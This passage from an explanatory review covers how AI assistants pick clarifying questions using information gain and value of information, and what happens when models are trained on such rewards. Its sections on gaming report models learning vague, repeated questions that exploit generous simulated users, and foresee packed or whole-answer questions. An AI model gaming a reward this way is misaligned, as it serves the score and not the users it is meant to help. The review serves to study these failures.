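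The customer would find this absurd. The problem arises because the answer model gives every reply an independent 10% chance of being wrong. If the assistant misheard the customer because of noise, the second reply might well correct the mistake. But a customer who misunderstood the question will probably misunderstand it again, so the second reply reveals less than the formula predicts. A better answer model would treat the two replies as related, and a penalty for repeating a question would account for the customer's annoyance.

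A model can also repeat a question because it has lost track of the conversation. Zhang and colleagues gave agents a record of the user's earlier replies and had them check each new question against it. This removed 20% of the questions that the judge had rated 4 or lower out of 10, but only 5% of those rated 8 or higher. When the agents reviewed their questions without the record, they removed low-rated and high-rated questions at similar rates. An EIG calculation needs the same record, because it gives a redundant question a low score only if the belief includes the earlier answer.

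### Badly timed questions

Expected information gain (EIG) doesn't depend on whether there is still time to use the answer. Asking which seat a passenger prefers reduces uncertainty by the same amount before and after the airline issues the ticket. Value of information (VoI) falls to zero once the passenger can no longer change seats, as long as the asker's list of actions is up to date.

The timing of questions is especially important for agents that work through hundreds of steps. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, point out that one wrong assumption near the start can lead to errors that nobody can undo. In 300 sessions where the agents decided for themselves when to ask, they found that no frontier model asked within the best period. The models' behavior ranged from asking too much, in 52% of sessions, to never asking.

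Where a question appears also affects whether people answer it. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) describes several studies of AI assistants that ask about a user's health. In one study nearly everyone answered the questions, but in the next, where some of the assistant's responses were long and had questions in the middle or at the end, only 1 of 10 participants answered them directly. One participant thought the assistant "just ends with some rhetorical questions to consider". An EIG calculation that assumes a reply would have scored all of these questions too high. Including the chance that people ignore a question, as the survey method in the previous section does, would lower their scores.

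Earlier questions may also affect the user's patience. In the web search experiment, people saved an average of 0.65 correct results from a page with a high-quality question if the previous question had also been good, and 0.32 if it had been poor. Results varied so much between people that this difference could be due to chance. If the effect is real, a developer could account for it by making the penalty for asking a question depend on the questions before it. A poor question would then lose points for making the user less willing to engage with the next one.

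### Reassuring questions

People sometimes value questions that reveal almost nothing. Suppose an assistant is 98% sure that a traveller wants to leave on Friday. "You're leaving on Friday, right?" has an EIG of at most 0.14 bits, so it would score lower than almost any question about the traveller's tastes. But if a ticket for the wrong day would waste £300, asking the question saves a traveller who answers truthfully £6 on average. VoI can therefore explain some of the appeal of confirmation questions.

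People also disagree with the scores because being asked a question changes how they feel and behave. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is That Clear?* with 180 people who used an assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or an apartment. Half answered two clarifying questions before getting a recommendation, and the other half got a recommendation immediately. Each person made three decisions. The recommendation met all the stated requirements in one decision and broke one requirement in each of the other two.

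| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Felt that the assistant understood them (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Felt a need to double-check (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Time spent reading the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct recommendation unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty recommendation unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who answered questions were happier with the assistant and more willing to accept its recommendations, including the faulty ones. They accepted 60% of recommendations with a fault in a part of the decision they had answered a question about, compared with 43% when the fault was elsewhere. For example, the assistant might ask whether someone wanted to install a lock themselves, then make a recommendation that fit their answer but included a part that took two weeks to arrive, when the lock had to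 be in place within one week.

The assistant used the answers to its questions, and people who answered them later asked for fewer changes to suit their tastes. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of getting a more personal recommendation. The decisions were also imaginary, and people may check more carefully when they spend their own money.

Even so, the result contradicts VoI's assumption that a question changes only what the asker knows. Suppose 20% of an assistant's recommendations contain a fault like these. At the acceptance rates in the table, out of every 100 recommendations, users who aren't asked anything would accept 7.8 faulty ones, and users who answer questions would accept 10.4. The questions would have to reduce the share of faulty recommendations from 20% to 15% to bring the number back to 7.8.

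A developer could include this effect by scoring the recommendation the user finally accepts instead of the one the assistant first makes. That would require a model of how carefully people check recommendations after each kind of question, which can't be derived from probabilities about the user's intent. Adding satisfaction to the utility is easier, but it would reward a question for making people feel understood whether or not the recommendation was right. The developer would also have to decide how much weight to give comfort when it makes people less likely to notice a mistake. That depends on what the user and the developer think an assistant is for, so it can't be settled by calculating information.

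## What happens when a model is trained to raise its information gain?

Models trained to raise their information gain usually ask better questions and complete somewhat more tasks. The results are much weaker when information gain is the only reward, and two research teams saw models learn to ask vague questions that simulated users answered too generously. None of the conversations described below involved real users.

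A score's faults are more likely to show up when a model is trained on it than when a program uses it to pick the best of ten ordinary questions. Those ten may not include any that score well for the wrong reason, but a model in training tries thousands of questions and repeats whatever scores well.

### Learning from pairs of questions

Mazzaccara, Testoni and Bernardi (2024), in *Learning to Ask Informative Questions*, trained a small model, Llama 2 7B, on Twenty Questions. Each training game had a list of eight objects from two categories, such as four birds and four mammals. The model wrote a question and answered it for every object on the list, and these answers were used to calculate the question's expected information gain (EIG). It kept writing questions until one split the list in half, which gives an EIG of 1 bit.

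The researchers used DPO to train the model on 55,000 pairs, each matching one of these perfect questions with one that scored below 0.8 bits. With perfect questions, the number of remaining objects is always eight, four or two, so any question below 0.8 bits either singled out one object among eight or ruled out nothing. The training therefore taught the model to avoid very poor questions more than to tell good ones from perfect ones.

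In the tests, GPT-3.5 answered the questions. EIG is averaged over won games only.

| Test (objects per game) | Success before | Success after | EIG before | EIG after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New objects, mostly familiar categories (8) | 56.7% | 68.9% | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Everyday things, new categories (8) | 51.1% | 61.1% | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Celebrities (8) | 71.1% | 72.2% | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| New objects, mostly familiar categories (16) | 44.4% | 51.1% | 0.31 | 0.38 |
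| Objects and abstract ideas (29) | 17.2% | 31.0% | 0.31 | 0.28 |

The better questions carried over to new subjects. With celebrities, for example, the trained model needed 5.1 questions to win a game instead of 7.6, though its success rate hardly changed. In the last row, success rose while EIG fell slightly, but that test had only 29 games, of which the model won nine instead of five. The trained model may also have won harder games, whose questions then counted towards its average.

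One improvement was in the questions the model asked after a "no". After learning that the hidden animal wasn't a bird, the untrained model asked whether it was a mammal, although only mammals remained. The trained model asked whether it was a large hoofed animal, which split the four remaining animals in half. In the eight-object games with mostly familiar categories, 62% of the trained model's questions after a "no" still gained no information, down from 74% before training.

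Mazzaccara and colleagues also trained a version that simply imitated games made up of perfect questions. Its EIG rose in all three eight-object tests, but its success rate fell from 56.7% to 46.6% in the first and from 71.1% to 46.7% with celebrities. Average EIG in won games can therefore rise even when a model wins less often.

### Choosing the training examples

In CLAIM, Yang and colleagues use information gain only to choose which of three questions the model should imitate. They calculate it by comparing how much five models' responses agree before and after a simulated reply. The model then learns from about 10,000 examples, some with a clarifying question and some with a direct answer.

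To test the effect of selecting questions by information gain, they trained another version on questions chosen without it. An LLM judge checked whether each model asked about the same missing detail as a reference question. Selecting by information gain raised the match rate from 43.1% to 55.2% on one benchmark, from 50.5% to 71.6% on IN3 and from 45.0% to 62.3% on CLAMBER. The rate at which the model correctly decided to ask rose by only 1.6 to 4.6 percentage points.

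This is good evidence that information gain can pick better examples, but it doesn't show that the user's final answer improved. We also can't learn much from it about gaming, because the model copies selected questions and never searches for higher scores. Yang and colleagues also add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several outputs and becomes more likely to produce those with a higher reward. But that reward measures agreement with the decisions in the training data, not information gain. After this stage, the match with the reference questions rose by less than 2 points on two benchmarks and fell from 71.6% to 63.2% on IN3.

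People took part only by reading the models' outputs. Three experts and a group of general users compared CLAIM's outputs with those of other models, and for most of those models they preferred CLAIM's more often than not. They didn't compare the versions trained with and without information gain.

### A reward for revealing the user's goal

Deng and colleagues use information gain directly as the reward. They trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters, called the clarifier, to work beside an agent that handles shop and airline requests. After the agent uses a tool, the clarifier can ask the user a question or stay silent. The reward is

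R = (1/L) [log p(goal | conversation, question, reply) − log p(goal | conversation)]

where the goal is a written statement of what the user wants and L is its length in tokens. Silence earns zero.

In one example, a customer wants to exchange black sneakers for grey ones and pay with a particular gift card. Asking whether the customer still wants the grey sneakers scored −0.05, because the reply only repeated known facts. Asking for the payment method scored 0.65, meaning each token of the goal became about 1.9 times as probable on average.

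The paper reports that the trained clarifier improved task success by 3.7%, meaning percentage points. Averaged over five agents, success rose from 23.6% without a clarifier to 27.3% with it, a relative increase of about 16%. The gain was 1.4 points on shop tasks, which resembled the training data, and 5.4 points on airline tasks, which were absent from its training data. The average gives both groups equal weight, although there were 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. Weighted by the number of tasks, the gain is about 2.6 points.

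With one of the five agents, Deng and colleagues also compared different rewards:

| Clarifier | Shop success | Airline success | Average | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 14.3% | 15.4% | 0 |
| Untrained | 16.5% | 13.3% | 14.9% | 4.2 |
| Trained with an LLM judge | 18.3% | 8.0% | 13.2% | 2.9 |
| Trained on the goal's probability after the reply | 15.6% | 10.0% | 12.8% | 2.4 |
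| Trained on information gain | 18.3% | 17.3% | 17.8% | 1.3 |

Information gain and the LLM judge did equally well on shop tasks. The judge did much worse on airline tasks, but the gap was only about five tasks out of 50. Better questions also had little room to help, because the agent succeeded in just 18.0% of tasks even when it received the complete request at the start.

The row for the goal's probability after the reply leaves out the subtraction in the formula. This should make no difference, because the training compares each question only with others written at the same point in the same conversation, and the subtracted term is the same for all of them. The exception would be if the training scored silence differently. Average success still differed by 5 points, so some of the other gaps in the table may also come from chance or from details of the training.

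The reward also doesn't depend on whether the agent can still use the reply. In one airline case, the clarifier asked whether a $600 limit applied to the upgrade or to the whole trip. It was a sensible question, but the agent had already bought the upgrade.

### Information gain as the only reward

Deng and colleagues' reward can be calculated only if the user's true goal is known. *InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by measuring how much a reply changes what the agent does next. It calculates the probability of the agent's next action given the real reply, then replaces the reply with "No information found" and calculates it again. The reward is the average difference in log probability per token.

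The method adds a reward for information gain to one for completing the task. The task reward alone often provides no training signal, because the method compares a group of five attempts at the same task and all five may get the same result. Early in training, this happened in 76% of groups for one model on a long customer-service test. Information gain can still distinguish a failed attempt that obtained the customer's order number from one that obtained nothing. When the attempts differ in success, the method gives information gain less weight.

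The table shows average results over 13 measures, including travel planning, programming and customer service. The measures use different scales, so results can only be meaningfully compared within a column.

| Training reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.267 | 0.326 |
| Information gain only | 0.312 | 0.319 |
| Best rival method, without this reward | 0.410 | 0.416 |
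| Both, with a fixed weight | 0.400 | 0.425 |
| Both, with the adjusted weight | 0.455 | 0.481 |

Training on information gain alone helped one model a little and left the other slightly worse than before training. Adding information gain to the task reward was useful, but the benefit was clear only when the weight on information gain fell once the task results became informative.

Kong and colleagues also prove that an agent can't succeed reliably without gaining information. To pick the right one of M equally likely goals with an error rate of at most δ, it needs at least

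log₂ M − H₂(δ) − δ log₂(M − 1)

bits. To name the right one of the four lunch customers 90% of the time, for example, the assistant needs at least 2 − 0.469 − 0.158 = 1.37 bits. The converse doesn't hold. An agent can collect all of this information and then order the wrong dish, or keep asking about things that don't affect the order, and a reward for information alone doesn't penalize either.

### Rewarding what happens afterwards

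A developer can instead reward a question for its effect on the task. *CLARINET* (Chi, Lin and colleagues, 2024), an early example, helps people find a book they only vaguely remember among 1,877 titles. GPT-3.5 wrote candidate questions and also played the user. The researchers kept a question for training only if the reply put the right book in the search engine's top ten or moved it up by at least ten places. They then trained a small model to write such questions.

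After nine questions, the right book ranked first in 58.5% of searches with CLARINET, 48.9% when a program chose questions by EIG, and 42.2% when it chose them at random. A method that chose the question expected to change the belief most, measured by KL divergence, reached 50.0%. With that method, the right book ranked first at some point in 77.7% of searches, slightly more than the 76.4% with CLARINET.

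The comparison favours training on results, but the two methods differ in more than their criteria. CLARINET generated its own questions, while the EIG method chose from GPT-3.5's list and used a small model to predict replies. CLARINET also uses only the search results right after each reply, so it would miss a question that becomes useful later.

*CollabLLM* (2025) looks further ahead by simulating several continuations of the conversation after a model's response during training. It rewards the response according to how well those continuations serve the user's goal. In the earlier train ticket example, this could reward asking about the day, even though the answer is useless until the assistant also knows the time. The method needs a score for whole conversations and a realistic simulation of the user's replies. The reward for a question also depends on what the model does next, so a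 later mistake can lower the reward for a good question.

Another drawback of scoring only the final response, according to *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025), is that a long response is hard to compare with an incomplete reference and that useful questions are rare early in training. The paper therefore rewards a question if the reply reveals any of the information hidden from the model. This reward gives more frequent feedback but doesn't distinguish a crucial fact from a trivial one.

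*Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) combines the two approaches. A question earns an immediate reward for each new piece of information, up to a cap, plus an estimate of how well the rest of the conversation will go. If the cap were three pieces, a question that obtained eight would earn the same immediate reward as one that obtained three. The cap is meant to stop a single high-gain question from dominating training, and it also weakens the incentive to ask for everything at once.

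### Gaming that researchers have observed

Deng and colleagues' warning about overly helpful simulated users came from their own early experiments. The clarifier trained with such a user soon learned to ask repeatedly whether the user had any more information to provide. It earned high rewards but did poorly on tasks that required specific questions. Deng and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

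Training with a stricter simulated user, who answers vague questions with replies such as "No, that's all", solved the problem. The tests still used the more helpful simulated user. Training with the stricter user may teach a model to avoid open questions even when they would help. A real customer might respond to "Is there anything else I should know?" by mentioning something that no specific question would have uncovered.

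Kong and colleagues measured the same kind of gaming. They classified questions as targeted, such as a request for an order number, or generic, such as "Could you tell me more?", and then looked at the 10% of turns with the highest information reward. With the adjusted weight, 58.8% of these turns were targeted questions and 12.4% were generic. With a fixed weight, the shares were 32.3% and 31.2%, and generic questions earned a higher average reward than targeted ones. Conversations also grew from 10.4 to 13.5 turns. The fixed-weight version still rewarded task success, so adding task success to the reward isn't enough to prevent gaming if information gain is weighted too heavily.

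### Gaming that the formulas predict

The easiest way to raise information gain is to ask for the whole answer. "Which of the four are you?" had the highest EIG of the lunch questions for this reason. In GuessingGame, Hutson and colleagues had a separate model reject "What is the object?" and similar questions and make the asker try again. Battleship's yes-or-no rule has a similar effect because it limits every question to 1 bit. A real assistant could ask "What exactly do you want, in full detail?", which would score very well if the answer model assumed a complete reply, but people seldom give one, even with complete instructions in front of them.

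A model can also pack several questions into one message. Three independent yes-or-no questions can provide up to 3 bits, and a fixed penalty per message further encourages packing because it stays the same however many questions the user has to answer. Deng and colleagues tell the clarifier to ask only one concise question. Neither they nor Kong and colleagues count packed questions, so how often training leads to them is unknown.

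Errors in the scoring model can also give bad questions high scores. In the study by Mazzaccara and colleagues, the scoring model must answer "yes" or "no" for each object, even when a question is too vague to have a clear answer. If its answers to a vague question were effectively random, they would split eight objects evenly 27% of the time, and the question would enter the training data as a perfect one.

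A different weakness of Deng and colleagues' reward is that it depends on how many tokens of the goal a reply makes easier to predict. Suppose a goal has 50 tokens, including an eight-digit card number with one token per digit. Learning the number earns a reward of about 0.37 if all digits were equally likely. Learning which of two equally likely colours the customer wants earns about 0.014, although a wrong colour would ruin the exchange as surely as a wrong number. A model trained on this reward could learn to prefer questions about long codes.

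The reward in *InfoPO* can be positive even when a reply reveals nothing about the user's goal. Kong and colleagues prove that the reward's average equals the mutual information between the reply and the next action, but their proof compares the real reply with an average over possible replies, whereas the training compares it with "No information found". If a user says "Go ahead" whatever the agent asks, the agent will probably still act differently than it would after "No information found", and the question then earns a reward.
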